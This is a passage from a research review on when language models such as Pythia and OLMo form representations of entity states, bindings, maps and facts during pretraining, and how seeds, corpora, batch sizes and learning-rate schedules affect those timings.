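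Drożdż and Heilbron argue that the boxes task is closer to running a program than reading a story. Their result shows that a model can pass one test of tracking with far less training than another seems to require. As they acknowledge, it cannot show that training on code is unnecessary, because the training data for both Pythia and OLMo 2 include code. The questions also differ. A model needs only the latest sentence about the key to say where it is, but to say what is in Box 1, it has to collect objects from several sentences and leave out any that have since been removed.

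### How finished models handle a removal

In May 2026, Tang and colleagues published a study of how CodeLlama-13B and two other finished models solve the boxes task. They found no running record of every box's contents. Instead, the model appears to combine the operations in parallel once it sees the question, because a box's earlier contents and its final contents were most decodable around the same layers. If the model had worked through the operations one after another in successive layers, a probe should have recovered the earlier contents from earlier layers and the final contents from later ones.

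Adding an object works much like binding. Some attention heads link the new object to its box, and others use the object's position in the text to retrieve it when the model reaches the question. Adding and binding use partly different heads but pass on the position in much the same form.

The model uses a different mechanism to remove an object, marking it with a tag that makes it a less likely answer later. When Tang and colleagues erased the tag at the object's own token, the removed object reappeared in the model's answer. Erasing the tag at the box number did not bring the object back. The tag therefore suppresses the object everywhere, not just in the box it left. To move an object, the model combines the two operations by tagging the object as removed and linking its new box to it.

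A model can score well on the standard benchmark by using a shortcut that fails on slightly different texts. Each object in the benchmark appears in only one box, so a model can suppress a removed object for every box and still answer correctly. Tang and colleagues wrote new tests where this shortcut fails. If the key is in Box 3 and the text says "Remove the key from Box 0", the key should stay in Box 3. CodeLlama-13B left it out in 84% of such cases and Llama-3.1-70B in 49%. When a key was removed from one box and then put in another, CodeLlama-13B did not account for the second step in 62% of cases and Llama-3.1-70B in 1%.

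None of the three models is from Pythia or OLMo, and smaller or less trained models may use other methods. If their methods are similar, they may not learn to update entity states all at once. Adding an object uses much of the same mechanism as binding, so a model could learn it soon after it learns to bind. Removing an object also requires the tag, so a model could learn that later. A checkpoint that had learned only to add objects would correctly list the key in its new box but would also still list it in the old one.

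### Why Pythia-410M passes one test and fails another

Drożdż and Heilbron report human-level tracking in Pythia-410M, but the binding probe does not score above the baseline at any point in the model's training. Updating requires binding, so the two results seem to conflict.

The binding test makes recall much harder than Drożdż and Heilbron's stories do. The probe experiment used six pairs as well as unrelated text, while the stories have at most four objects and only a short sentence, such as "She glanced out the window", before the continuation. In Ravulapalli and Chadha's capacity study, Pythia-410M recalled a single pair more than 90% of the time, but with three pairs its accuracy fell more than halfway to chance. Unrelated text hurt it even more. Inserting 256 random tokens cut its accuracy on a single pair by over half, the largest loss among 12 models.

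The number of pairs can't be the whole explanation, because a probe recovers the right task from Pythia-1.4B with six pairs, even though that model, like Pythia-12B, reaches its limit at four by the same measure. Sensitivity to unrelated text is a better candidate because it distinguishes the 410M model.

Choosing between two answers is also easier than choosing among six, but this explains only part of the gap. Suppose a model's scores for the answers are independent and normally distributed, with a higher mean for the right answer. A model that picks the right one of two answers 79% of the time would then pick the right one of six about half the time, but Pythia-410M did no better than the 1/K baseline on the list task. Wrong continuations that name a place absent from the story may explain more of the gap, since a model can reject them without any binding.

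Another possibility is that Pythia-410M represents the position of the right fact in a form that the task probe can't read. This could explain why the probe failed, but not why the model's own answers were also at the baseline. The most direct way to resolve the conflict would be to run the probe on the stories themselves, using the current place as the label.

### Following an update through training

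Literature searches found no study that follows updating through the checkpoints of Pythia or OLMo. The behavioural test would be cheap for the smaller models, since it needs only the probabilities of two continuations. Researchers could compare the story in which Anna moves the key with a copy that omits the move, and compute for each

d = ln p(bag) − ln p(drawer)

A model that binds the key to a place and updates that place should give a negative d in stories without the move and a positive d in stories with it. If d is negative in both kinds of story, the model has bound the key to the drawer but hasn't updated the key's place. If d is positive in both, the model may prefer the word "bag". Swapping the two places in half of the stories would reveal that preference. Adding stories in which the bag is emptied would test whether the model does more than choose the last place mentioned with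 the key.

Probing would require similar care. When Ravulapalli and Chadha applied a probe to the boxes task in finished models, it recovered the place first given for an object 54 to 87% of the time, but the current place at most 29%. In the story about the key, such a probe would mostly return "drawer" even after the move. Ravulapalli and colleagues found a related limit in the finished Pythia-1.4B, where probe accuracy on the model's errors fell close to the baseline when a later instruction replaced a noun's task. Scoring the old and new places separately at each checkpoint would keep researchers from mistaking a rise in binding for the formation of an updated state.

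## Whether the order of formation agrees between Pythia and OLMo

If Pythia and OLMo form the same representation at the same time, its timing probably doesn't depend on the details of one corpus. But "the same time" has several senses, and two models can agree in one but not another.

### Five clocks

Researchers could measure training progress by updates, tokens seen, the share of the run completed, the loss reached, or the number of times the model has seen the relevant text. Suppose that Pythia-6.9B and OLMo-2-7B both learn the capital of Portugal at step 4,000, and that "Portugal" and "Lisbon" appear together 20 times per billion tokens in Pythia's corpus and 10 times in OLMo 2's. The step and the frequencies are invented, but the batch sizes and run lengths are real.

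| Clock | Pythia-6.9B | OLMo-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Updates | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| Tokens seen | 8.4 billion | 16.8 billion |
| Share of pretraining completed | 2.8% | 0.43% |
| Times the two names have appeared together | 168 | 168 |

The models agree when training is measured in updates or exposures, but differ by a factor of two in tokens and a factor of 6.5 in share of the run. Exposures are probably the most useful measure for a single fact, given the co-occurrence thresholds found in OLMo. The share of the run matters mostly because the learning rate follows a schedule.

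Pythia and OLMo tokenizers split text differently, so the models can be compared by their total loss on the same text but not by their loss per token. For example, if a passage has 250 tokens for Pythia at an average loss of 2.50, and 225 tokens for OLMo 2 at 2.78, both totals are about 625, so the models predict the passage equally well. This comparison still gives a model an advantage on text that resembles its training data.

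A difference in batch size alone can make two models form the same ability at different points in training, whether those points are measured in steps or tokens. An induction head is an attention head that continues a repeated sequence, for example by predicting "Kovacs" after "Anna" if "Anna Kovacs" appeared earlier. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) finds that with smaller batches or shorter sequences, these heads form after more steps but fewer tokens. OLMo-2-7B processes twice as many tokens per step as Pythia because its sequences are twice as long. If the finding carries over and Pythia forms induction heads at step 1,000, OLMo-2-7B should form them between step 500, when it has processed as many tokens as Pythia had at step 1,000, and step 1,000.

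Comparing the order of formation avoids most of these problems. Updates, tokens and share of the run increase together within a run, so switching between them can't change which of two facts came first. Measuring by exposures can change the order, because each fact has its own count. A rare fact may be the last that a model learns and still need the fewest exposures.

### The implicit curriculum

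Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared this order across model families in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?* Their "implicit curriculum hypothesis" is that models acquire skills in a stable order, learning simple skills before the combinations built from them. They tested OLMo-2 at 1B, 7B and 13B, Olmo 3 at 7B, and Pythia at 410M, 1.4B and 12B. They also tested two 7B models from LLM360, another open project. Amber was trained mainly on natural language, and Crystal was trained on more code. They used about 20 checkpoints per model from the first trillion training tokens, or from all 300 billion for Pythia.

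The 91 tasks consist of 53 simple ones, such as turning "run" into "running", and 38 composites, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING". An answer counts as correct only if it exactly matches the expected one. In the main analysis, a task's emergence point is the first checkpoint at which accuracy exceeds 80%. Tasks that never reach the threshold are tied for last. Liu and colleagues calculated the rank correlation between the emergence orders of each pair of models.

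The correlations averaged 0.81 over 45 pairs and ranged from 0.64 to 0.93. Copying emerged first, followed by simple changes to strings, questions about a short passage and pronoun resolution. Logic and simple world knowledge came later, and multi-step arithmetic came later still.

Similar size seems to matter more than a shared suite. The order in OLMo-2-1B agrees better with the order in Pythia-1.4B (0.92) than with that in OLMo-2-13B (0.72), and OLMo-2-13B agrees much better with Pythia-12B (0.83) than with Pythia-410M (0.64). The extra code in Crystal's training data makes little difference, since its order correlates at 0.87 with Amber's.

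Only a few of the tasks concern world states:

| Task | What the model has to do | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | Recall the capital | 184 |
| Country to currency | Recall the currency | 198 |
| Location extraction | Say where the mat is, after reading about a mat in the kitchen | 20 |
| Name memory | Memorise 30 pairs of first and last names, then give the first name for a last name | 30 |

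The first two test stored facts about countries, the third tests reading a location from the text, and the fourth tests binding. None of the four requires coordinates or the date of an event. The closest to a test of changing state is a composite in which Nora gives apples to Ben, Ben gives one to Li, and the model must judge a claim about who received apples first.

Models generally do well on passage questions before they do well on world knowledge, but they may already know some capitals when they learn to read locations. The capitals task counts as emerged only when a model knows more than 80% of the capitals, including those of countries that the training text rarely mentions. The location task has only 20 questions, so one answer changes its accuracy by 5 percentage points.

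### How much of the agreement is about order

Tasks that neither model learns can produce a high correlation by themselves. If two models learn the same five tasks out of ten, but in exactly opposite orders, the rank correlation is still 0.72, because the five tasks that both fail are tied for last place in both rankings. Some of the reported agreement may therefore reflect which tasks are too difficult for both models, rather than the order in which they learn the rest. Shared failures could also explain why models of similar size agree best. Recalculating the correlations using only the tasks that both models learn would show whether they learn those tasks in a similar order.

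Liu and colleagues also tried thresholds relative to each model's best accuracy on the task. With these thresholds, every task has an emergence point unless the model never answers correctly. The table shows their averages for all model pairs in this analysis, and averages calculated from their results for the 12 pairs that match a Pythia model with an OLMo model.

| Rule for the emergence point | All 36 pairs | Pythia–OLMo pairs | Lowest Pythia–OLMo pair |
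|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of 50% | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.60 |
| Accuracy of 80%, three checkpoints in a row | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| 50% of the model's best accuracy | 0.53 | 0.38 | 0.09 |
| 80% of the model's best accuracy | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.08 |

With a threshold of half the best accuracy, the average correlation is 0.81 among the Pythia models and 0.59 among the OLMo models, but only 0.38 between the two suites, so the suite does seem to matter under this rule.

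Liu and colleagues prefer fixed thresholds because a weak model can reach half of a very low best score without being able to do the task. That is a good reason to distrust the low correlations, but shared failures are still a problem. Run length may also contribute to the low correlations, because a model's best accuracy depends on how long it trains, and the OLMo models trained on up to a trillion tokens while Pythia trained on 300 billion. Cutting the OLMo curves off at 300 billion tokens would test this.

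The main table of 45 pairs includes Pythia-2.8B, which is missing from the paper's list of models and from the appendix that reports the other thresholds. The standard upload of that model is corrupt, so the 36 pairs without it are more reliable evidence. With fixed thresholds, they lead to much the same conclusion.

The checkpoints are also too far apart to show the order of anything that happens early in training. In OLMo, twenty checkpoints over a trillion tokens are about 50 billion tokens apart on average, and even in Pythia they are 15 billion apart. Most of the early rise in factual recall that Ravfogel and colleagues measured in Pythia-6.9B would fall between two neighbouring checkpoints.

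Simple skills precede composite ones less consistently than the overall correlation suggests. In 22 of 76 cases, a composite emerged before at least one of the tasks it combines. Researchers therefore can't assume that a model learns binding before updating just because an update seems to require a binding, and would have to measure both.

*On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) reports another order that OLMo-2-1B and Pythia-12B share. It measures how easily a small adjustment makes a model answer in a particular writing system. A small trained change to the weights worked at the first checkpoint tested (2.1 billion tokens for Pythia-12B). An adjustment that only adds a constant worked later, after about 50 times as many tokens in Pythia-12B. But the weight change is more flexible, so one would expect it to work earlier in any model.

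### Three phases in the shape of the vectors

Researchers can also compare the suites without choosing tasks. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* measures how widely a model's vectors spread out, using the final-layer vector at the last token of each of 15,000 web passages. Let pᵢ be the share of the vectors' total variance that lies along the i-th of their principal directions. Then

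RankMe = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

is roughly the number of directions in use. If four directions have equal variance, RankMe is 4. If one has 85% of the variance and the other three have 5% each, it is 1.8. The study's second measure, α, describes how quickly the variance falls from the strongest direction to the weakest. The variance along the i-th direction is roughly proportional to i^(−α), so a larger α means that fewer directions dominate.

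In both OLMo-2 and Pythia, the vectors go through three phases. They first collapse onto a few directions while the learning rate is rising. They then expand, and RankMe grows to two or three times its low point. Finally, RankMe falls again as variance concentrates in the strongest directions. Pythia's predictions match the frequencies of short word sequences most closely near the end of the expansion. Accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, rises mainly during the final compression.

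The study shows the phases as curves and gives no token counts for their boundaries, but it places OLMo-2-7B's step 1,000 (4.2 billion tokens) in the first phase, when the model's output is still repetitive. *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* gives more precise dates for Pythia. It calculated RankMe for seven sets of prompts, including one on factual recall, in the deduped 160M, 410M and 2.8B models. RankMe fell by 50 to 90%, reached its minimum between steps 32 and 256 (0.07 to 0.54 billion tokens), and then partly recovered.

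The first two phases therefore occur in the same order in both suites, but seemingly at different times. OLMo-2-7B is apparently still in the first phase after nearly four times as many updates and eight times as many tokens as Pythia took to reach its minimum in RankMe. This comparison is rough because the two studies used different texts, and repetitive output is not the same as a RankMe minimum. If the difference is real, the learning-rate schedule may explain it, since OLMo 2's rate rises until step 2,000. The timing of the collapse would then depend more on the developers' settings than on what the model has learned about the world.

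*Tracing the Representation Geometry* reproduces all three phases seen in both suites using a small linear classifier, provided that some classes are much more common than others and the vectors have fewer dimensions than there are classes. Removing either condition eliminates the compression phase. Pythia and OLMo meet both conditions, as almost any language model does, because some tokens are far more common than others and each model has many more tokens in its vocabulary than dimensions in its vectors. The shared phases may therefore show only that both suites were trained in the usual way.

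The phases may also be less regular than three stages imply. OLMo-2-7B shows signs of another expansion and compression late in training, which Pythia's shorter run could not have revealed. *Learning is Forgetting* (2026) measures the phases differently, by how much information the vectors keep about the input and the output. In that paper, the 7B model expands and then compresses as expected, but the 1B model completes only the expansion.

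### Why the phases don't date a map

A coordinate probe uses only two directions, so a map could form with hardly any effect on RankMe. Those two directions also need not be among the strongest. *Tracing the Representation Geometry* tested how much the strongest directions matter for answering four-choice science questions. Removing the top ten left accuracy almost unchanged, at 85% in Pythia-1B and 97% in OLMo-2-7B. Keeping only those ten reduced it to 23% and 16%, below the 25% expected from guessing. In both suites, most of the information needed for the answers lies outside the directions that account for most of the variance.

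*The Geometric Anatomy* nevertheless argues that RankMe can signal difficult abilities before they emerge. Pythia-2.8B's accuracy on a logical deduction task was 0% up to step 10,000, 24% at step 50,000 and 50% at the end. RankMe on the same prompts reached its minimum at step 32 and recovered by step 1,000, about 49,000 steps before the ability emerged.

This is weak evidence of a link between the two events. A collapse at step 32 comes before anything the model learns later, whether or not the two are related. Pythia-410M went through the same collapse and recovery, yet its accuracy on the task peaked at 28% and then fell to 4%. The study therefore doesn't show that a collapse and recovery predict whether a model will learn the task.

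The study found no such gap for factual recall, possibly because it dates an ability in Pythia by the probability of the right answer instead of by accuracy. In the study's own small models, that probability was halfway to its final value when accuracy was still 0 to 15%. Using accuracy would probably give a later date for factual recall and could reveal a gap.

### Agreement and its causes

If Pythia and OLMo show the same order despite their different training data, the order is unlikely to be an accident of one corpus. But both corpora are mostly in English and contain code, and countries that are prominent in one are probably prominent in the other. These similarities could explain a shared order, and a model trained mainly on another language might learn in a different order.

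A difference between the suites is harder to interpret because their data, tokenizer, batch size, learning-rate schedule and run length all differ. Their architectures also differ in how they arrange attention and the feed-forward network within each layer and in how they rescale the vectors between layers.

Experiments that change one factor at a time can separate these causes. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* did this for architecture by training a Pythia-style transformer and two non-transformer models, Mamba and RWKV, on the same text in the same order, with the same tokenizer. From step 80 on, the probabilities the models gave to words in test sentences correlated at 0.93 or higher across architectures. Every model's predictions first came to resemble the frequencies of single words, then of word pairs, then of longer sequences.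 Pythia models trained on the Pile and GPT-2 models trained on a different web corpus showed the same progression.

Architecture is therefore unlikely to cause large differences early in training. But each of these runs covered only 2.1 billion tokens, as many as Pythia's first 1,000 steps, and the study did not include OLMo, so it can't show whether architecture affects when models learn rare facts or bindings.

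For world states, even an apparent agreement about when they form can be a coincidence. Pythia-6.9B's recall of facts and the first-generation OLMo-7B's recall of locations both reached about 80% within the first 170 billion tokens, but the two studies chose and tested their facts differently.

Pythia-1B and OLMo-2-1B would be the best pair for a first comparison of when spatial maps form. Their batches are the same size, so if their maps form after the same number of updates, they also form after the same number of tokens. With Ai2's early-training release, researchers could run the same coordinate probe on both models at matching steps. They could also count how often each place name had appeared in the two corpora by each checkpoint, to see whether the formation times agree more closely when measured in exposures to place names.

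## What one run on fixed data cannot show

If a probe on Pythia-1B first recovers latitude at step 2,000, after 4.2 billion tokens, that is a result about one training run. The broader claim that language models learn latitude after about 4 billion tokens holds only if the number of tokens would be about the same with different initial weights, with the same text in a different order, and with a different corpus. The timing must also depend on the text the model has read and not on the learning rate, which follows a fixed schedule over the same steps.

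Statistical tests within a single run don't support any of these assumptions. Ravulapalli and Chadha, for example, report p = 0.0004 for the rise in binding-probe accuracy in Pythia-1.4B. Accuracy rose from each of their seven checkpoints to the next, and the p-value is the probability that seven numbers in random order would rise or fall without exception:

2 / 7! = 2 / 5,040 ≈ 0.0004

This is good evidence that accuracy rose during this run, but the rise could come at a different time in a second run of Pythia-1.4B. The confidence intervals in the comparison of decoders have the same limit, because they describe how the results would vary if the same trained model were given other test prompts.

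### Ten runs of each small Pythia model

In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained Pythia nine more times at each of five sizes (14M, 31M, 70M, 160M and 410M), so there are now ten runs per size, including the original. Each new run changes only the seed, the random number that sets the initial weights and the order of the training text. Every run has 154 checkpoints, so the 45 new runs add about 7,000.

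Training went much the same way in nearly all the runs. Van der Wal and colleagues fitted probes for seven linguistic properties, such as parts of speech, coreference and named entities. The probes' scores began to improve around step 1,000 and for most properties were close to their final level by about step 10,000, or 21 billion tokens.

They also measured how much the timing of changes in the weights varies between runs. At each checkpoint, they calculated statistics of the weights, such as their overall size and variance. They then used a hidden Markov model to sort the checkpoints into five states, which most runs pass through in the same order. The table gives the average step at which the runs moved from each state to the next, and how much that step varied between runs.

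| Size | First to second | Second to third | Third to fourth | Fourth to fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14M | 5,000 ± 700 | 38,000 ± 3,500 | 72,000 ± 2,200 | 108,000 ± 2,700 |
| 31M | 7,000 ± 700 | 42,000 ± 2,600 | 69,000 ± 2,100 | 104,000 ± 2,000 |
| 70M | 6,000 ± 600 | 28,000 ± 3,100 | 58,000 ± 3,300 | 94,000 ± 2,500 |
| 160M | 2,000 ± 0 | 18,000 ± 800 | 61,000 ± 1,500 | 100,000 ± 1,600 |
| 410M | 18,000 ± 22,600 | 35,000 ± 24,100 | 73,000 ± 20,900 | 114,000 ± 4,900 |

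In the four smaller sizes, the variation between runs is at most 14% of the average date. At 410M, the variation for the first change is larger than the average date, even with two faulty runs left out. At least one of the other eight runs must therefore have undergone the first change after about step 39,000. These dates are for changes in the weights, not in any representation, but they show that close agreement among small models does not guarantee close agreement among larger ones.

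The two faulty runs, seeds 3 and 4 at 410M, had sudden loss spikes and unusually low final accuracy. Their weights began to differ from those of the other runs long before their accuracy fell. Even so, van der Wal and colleagues needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 steps to predict a run's final accuracy reliably. Ten runs are too few to estimate how common faulty runs are. With two faulty, the 95% confidence interval is about 3% to 56%. Pythia's larger sizes have only one run on each version of the Pile, so there is little to compare them with, although a loss spike would be a warning.

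Researchers comparing formation dates across seeds have to decide how to handle faulty runs, preferably before they see the dates. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026), which studies groups of models that differ only in seed, excludes a Pythia run if its loss on recent text is more than 0.01 nats per byte above the suite's median. A similar rule could work for formation dates.

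Runs with similar average scores can still differ on individual questions. van der Wal and colleagues compared each run's answers to multiple-choice science questions with those of the original model, using Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa reached about 0.7 around step 1,000, then fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000 and stayed there. The higher early value probably does not reflect shared knowledge, since van der Wal and colleagues suggest that all the models start by choosing the same wrong answers. If the models choose each of four options equally often, chance agreement is 25%, and a kappa of 0.5 means that two runs give the same answer to 62.5% of the questions. A date averaged over hundreds of facts could therefore be stable across seeds even if the dates for single facts are not.

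### When a mechanism forms and where

The best test of whether a formation date repeats across seeds is for a simple mechanism, attention heads that attend mainly to the previous token. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, looked for these heads using nine seeds at each of four sizes from 14M to 410M. They formed at around step 1,000, slightly earlier in larger models. A single curve fitted to all the runs at all the sizes explained 95% of the variation in the strongest head's attention to the previous token. The public checkpoints at this stage are about a factor of two apart in training steps, so smaller differences in timing would be hard to detect.

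The layer where the heads formed varied much more. In Pythia-14M, for example, they formed in layer 3 with some seeds and in layer 4 with others. If a coordinate representation also changes layers between seeds, a probe fixed at one layer could make it appear to form at different times in runs where it formed at the same time. Each run therefore needs its own probe layer, chosen using names excluded from the final score.

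Following many seeds through training is practical for small models. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025), which studies how attention heads help a model work out the meaning of an ambiguous word, repeated its analysis at all 154 checkpoints of nine Pythia-14M seeds.

None of these studies probed for coordinates, dates or entity states, and a literature search found no such probes on these runs. The named-entity probes in *PolyPythias* test only what kind of thing a name refers to.

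For maps, the existing checkpoints are enough. Gurnee and Tegmark included Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M in their study of finished models, so their list of world places could be run through 20 checkpoints of each of the ten runs at either size. Ten runs would also give a much more precise estimate of the average date than three. Suppose the date varies between runs with a standard deviation of one doubling, so a typical run is early or late by a factor of two. At 95% confidence, three runs would determine the average date only to within a factor of 5.6 in either direction, compared with 1.6 for ten runs.

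The PolyPythias models are too small for studying binding. In one of Ravulapalli and Chadha's experiments, probe accuracy in Pythia-410M stayed between 5.8% and 15.0%, below the baseline of 16.7%. The smallest model in which they found a decodable binding was the 1B. Van der Wal and colleagues mention ten 7B models trained with different seeds on 210 billion tokens, but the checkpoints are not public.

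### The same text in another order

The PolyPythias runs change the initial weights and the order of the text together. Pythia's training program shuffles the documents before packing them into sequences, so a new seed also changes which documents share a sequence. If a representation forms at the same point in training in all ten runs, neither factor matters much, but if the timing differs, the runs can't show which factor is responsible.

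An experimenter could separate the effects of initial weights and text order by training the untrained weights of one run on the text order of another, then comparing the new run with both. Van der Wal and colleagues released the necessary step-0 checkpoints and shuffled text for each seed. To study changes before step 10,000, the new run would need only 21 billion tokens, as long as it kept the learning-rate schedule for the full 143,000 steps. Several such crosses would be better than one, because a representation can form at similar steps in two runs by chance.

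How much the order should matter depends on how often the model has to see something before it learns it. Suppose that a fact appears r times per billion tokens on average and that the model needs to see it k times. In well-shuffled text, the k-th appearance comes after k/r billion tokens on average, with a standard deviation of √k/r. Dividing the second by the first gives

relative variation in the date = 1/√k

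Changing the order of the training data typically shifts the point at which a model learns a fact by about 3% if learning it takes 1,000 appearances of a name, and by 32% if it takes only 10. The real shifts are probably larger, because a name often appears several times in one document. A map that depends on thousands of common names should therefore form at nearly the same point whatever the order, but the point at which the model learns a single rare fact could change a great deal.

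Pythia's sizes share one data order, so if a rare fact appears five times between steps 3,000 and 4,000, every size receives those five examples at the same point. Several sizes might then learn the fact at the same time, but their results would not be independent evidence of when models learn it. Agreement across sizes does suggest that the timing depends little on the number of weights or their initial values. But it doesn't show whether the timing would change with a different corpus, tokenizer, batch size or general shape of the learning-rate schedule, because the sizes share these too. The same applies to binding, which Ravulapalli and Chadha decoded at three sizes of Pythia, all trained on the text in the same order.

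### Pythia with and without duplicates

Pythia includes models trained on the Pile and models trained on a deduplicated version of it. Comparing them can show whether repeated documents affect when a representation forms, but not what would happen with a different corpus, because both versions draw on the same sources.

With only one deduplicated run per size, a difference in dates could also come from the seed. The PolyPythias runs show how much the date varies on the standard Pile at 70M, 160M and 410M, the sizes that have both ten standard runs and a deduplicated model. If removing duplicates has no effect, the deduplicated model is equivalent to an eleventh run, and has an 18% (2/11) chance of having the earliest or latest date. Only a date far outside the range of the other ten would be good evidence of an effect.

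### Twenty-five corpora

*DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai and colleagues, 2025) offers a much better test. The team at Ai2 trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion weights, on each of 25 corpora with three seeds, producing 1,050 models and more than 30,000 checkpoints. The corpora include several large collections of web pages, mixtures of them, and selections made with different quality filters. Some are versions of Dolma with a part removed, such as its code or its Reddit posts.

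Models of the same size use the same batch size, learning rate and number of steps, so any difference between corpora in when a representation forms must come from the data or the seed. Different sizes are harder to compare than in Pythia because these settings change with size. For example, a step covers about 0.39 million tokens in the 150M model and 1.44 million in the 1B model.

The 1B models are the most useful for studying world states. They trained on 100 billion tokens, a third as many as Pythia, and all three runs on each corpus are complete. At smaller sizes, the runs with the second and third seeds had a limited compute budget. As in *PolyPythias*, each seed changes both the initial weights and the data order.

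Magnusson and colleagues found that benchmark accuracy can vary between seeds with a standard deviation of up to 2 percentage points in the 1B models. The effect on a formation date depends on how steep the curve is:

change in date, in doublings = change in score / rise in score per doubling

If accuracy rises by 5 points each time the amount of training doubles, a 2-point difference between seeds moves the date by 0.4 doublings, or a factor of 1.3. If accuracy rises by only 1 point per doubling, the same difference moves the date by a factor of 4. Dates taken from the flat end of a curve will therefore vary between seeds much more than dates taken from its steep part.

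Comparing two corpora would not be enough. Even if the corpus made no difference, all three models trained on educational web pages would form a map before all three trained on general web pages, or the reverse, in one case out of ten. Using all 25 corpora would be more convincing. Ai2 has released them, so researchers could count how often place names appear in each and check whether models form a map earlier on corpora with more of them. This would require running the coordinate probe on 75 models at perhaps 15 checkpoints each, but no new training.

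For entity state, the 1B models could also help show whether binding becomes decodable at the same point with different seeds, which cannot be tested with Pythia at this size. They could also help show whether a model needs code in its training data to track objects. Pythia and OLMo 2 both trained on code, but one version of Dolma in *DataDecide* leaves out the code and another leaves out both code and mathematics. Drożdż and Heilbron's stories could be used to compare models trained on these versions with models trained on the full corpus, which would show whether removing the code lowers accuracy or delays its rise. Some code probably remains in the web pages, so a small difference would be hard to interpret.

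### Inserting facts during training

Comparing whole corpora shows whether the data matter, but rarely which part of them matters. A corpus with more place names may also contain more encyclopedia pages, longer documents or better prose. The co-occurrence thresholds for facts in OLMo have the same weakness. Researchers have to change the training text to establish a cause.

Chang, Park and colleagues did this with the first generation of OLMo in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (2024). They resumed training from three checkpoints of the 7B model, at 177 billion, 500 billion and 1.5 trillion tokens, and from three similar checkpoints of the 1B model. They downloaded the OLMo training data so they could add their own text to it, according to Ai2's *Studying how models learn* (2025). Training then continued on the original batches, except that some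 sequences now began with an invented passage.

The 120 passages describe things that do not exist, such as the fortieth government of Mars, so the model's earlier training data could not have covered them. Chang and colleagues inserted 40 of them ten times each with the same wording, 100 steps apart. They inserted another 40 ten times each in different wordings, and the last 40 only once. After each step, they measured the log probability that the model gave to the correct ending of test sentences. Some test sentences were copied from the passages, some paraphrased them, and some required the model to combine several statements.

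The log probability rose soon after each insertion and then fell as the model read other text. Repeated insertions added up, because each came before the previous gain had disappeared. The fraction of the gain that remains is

R = (current log probability − log probability before the first insertion) / (peak log probability − log probability before the first insertion)

For example, if the log probability is −12 before the first insertion, −10 at its peak after the last one and −11 some time later, R is 0.5.

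Chang and colleagues found that R, the share of the original gain that remains, falls roughly in a straight line against the logarithm of the number of steps since the peak. For identical passages and copied test sentences, the 7B model at 500 billion tokens lost about 25% of the original gain with each tenfold increase in steps. Extending the line to zero suggests that the whole gain would be gone after about 105 billion tokens. If a fact appeared less than once in that many tokens, the model would lose each gain before the next appearance and might never learn the fact, however long it trained. This is a long extrapolation, because they measured forgetting for only about 1,500 steps, or 6 billion tokens.

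With batches one-sixteenth the size, the estimate falls from 105 billion tokens to 2.8 billion. Most of this difference disappears when time is measured in training steps, where the estimates are about 25,000 with the large batches and 10,700 with the small ones. Pythia's batches are half the size of OLMo's, so if forgetting in Pythia also takes about 25,000 steps, its gains would last for only about 52 billion tokens. Pythia could then fail to learn a rare fact that OLMo learns, even if both corpora mention it equally often.

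In the experiment's 7B model, an insertion raised the log probability by about as much at 177 billion tokens as at 1.5 trillion. If the model learns a fact late, this is therefore probably because the fact took longer to appear often enough, not because the model became better at learning from each appearance. This supports using exposure counts to predict dates, but only for later training, because Chang and colleagues did not study the first 168 billion tokens, when most of the changes seen in Pythia occur. The 1B model's earliest checkpoint also behaved much less regularly than its later ones.

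Chan and colleagues varied their small models' training data from the start, and tested comparisons of GDP as well as area. They made the frequencies of country names even or uneven, separately in the natural text and in the comparisons they added to it. The correct answers influenced the models' choices earliest and most strongly when both were even, and most weakly when both were uneven. All the models had the same architecture and were trained on the same amount of text, so the distribution of names in a corpus can affect how early an ability appears. As with the frequency phase, evening out the names in the natural text also changed its topics, which could explain part of the effect.

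No one has reported inserting places or dates to see how a model adds them to a map or timeline. Researchers could adapt Chang and colleagues' published code to insert passages about invented towns into OLMo's training data from the 500-billion-token checkpoint. After each insertion, a coordinate probe fitted to real places would show where the model locates the new towns. Half of the passages would name the country, and the rest would mention only local food, weather and institutions. If the towns in the second group also moved towards the right region, that would show that words associated with a region are enough to place a town on the map, even when the passage names no other place. This would be a causal test of what Karkada and colleagues found for months when they removed the month pairs from their word counts.

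### The learning-rate schedule

The learning rate rises during a warm-up period and then falls slowly until the end of training. In a single run, each training step corresponds to both an amount of text and a point on this schedule, so the step at which a representation forms can't show which of the two matters.

There is evidence that representations change with the learning rate schedule. van der Wal and colleagues measured the angle between their linguistic probes' directions at successive checkpoints. The angle was largest around step 2,000, which they give as the end of the warm-up, and then fell roughly in line with the learning rate to about 20 degrees. Some of the early rise could come from the checkpoint spacing, since the gaps between checkpoints grow during the first 1,000 steps and a longer gap allows more change.

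Chang and colleagues provide more direct evidence about facts. The 7B model seemed to forget identical passages more slowly late in training, when its learning rate was also lower. They then resumed training from all three checkpoints at the same constant learning rate. The last two columns give the share of the gain on test sentences copied from those passages that was lost with each tenfold increase in steps.

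| Tokens seen | Learning rate at the restart | Loss on the original schedule | Loss at a constant rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 177 billion | 0.000280 | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| 500 billion | 0.000237 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| 1.5 trillion | 0.000101 | 0.20 | 0.35 |

At a constant learning rate, the latest checkpoint no longer forgets more slowly than earlier ones, so the lower learning rate probably explains its advantage on the original schedule. The constant-rate runs used much smaller batches, so only figures within the same column are comparable. The result did not hold when the passages had different wordings and the questions required combining several statements. In that case, the loss at the constant rate fell from 0.30 at the first checkpoint to 0.22 at the last.

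A falling learning rate could therefore make a model appear to learn a fact at a particular time late in training. The model might see the fact equally often throughout training but answer correctly only after the rate has fallen, when it retains enough of what it learns from each exposure.

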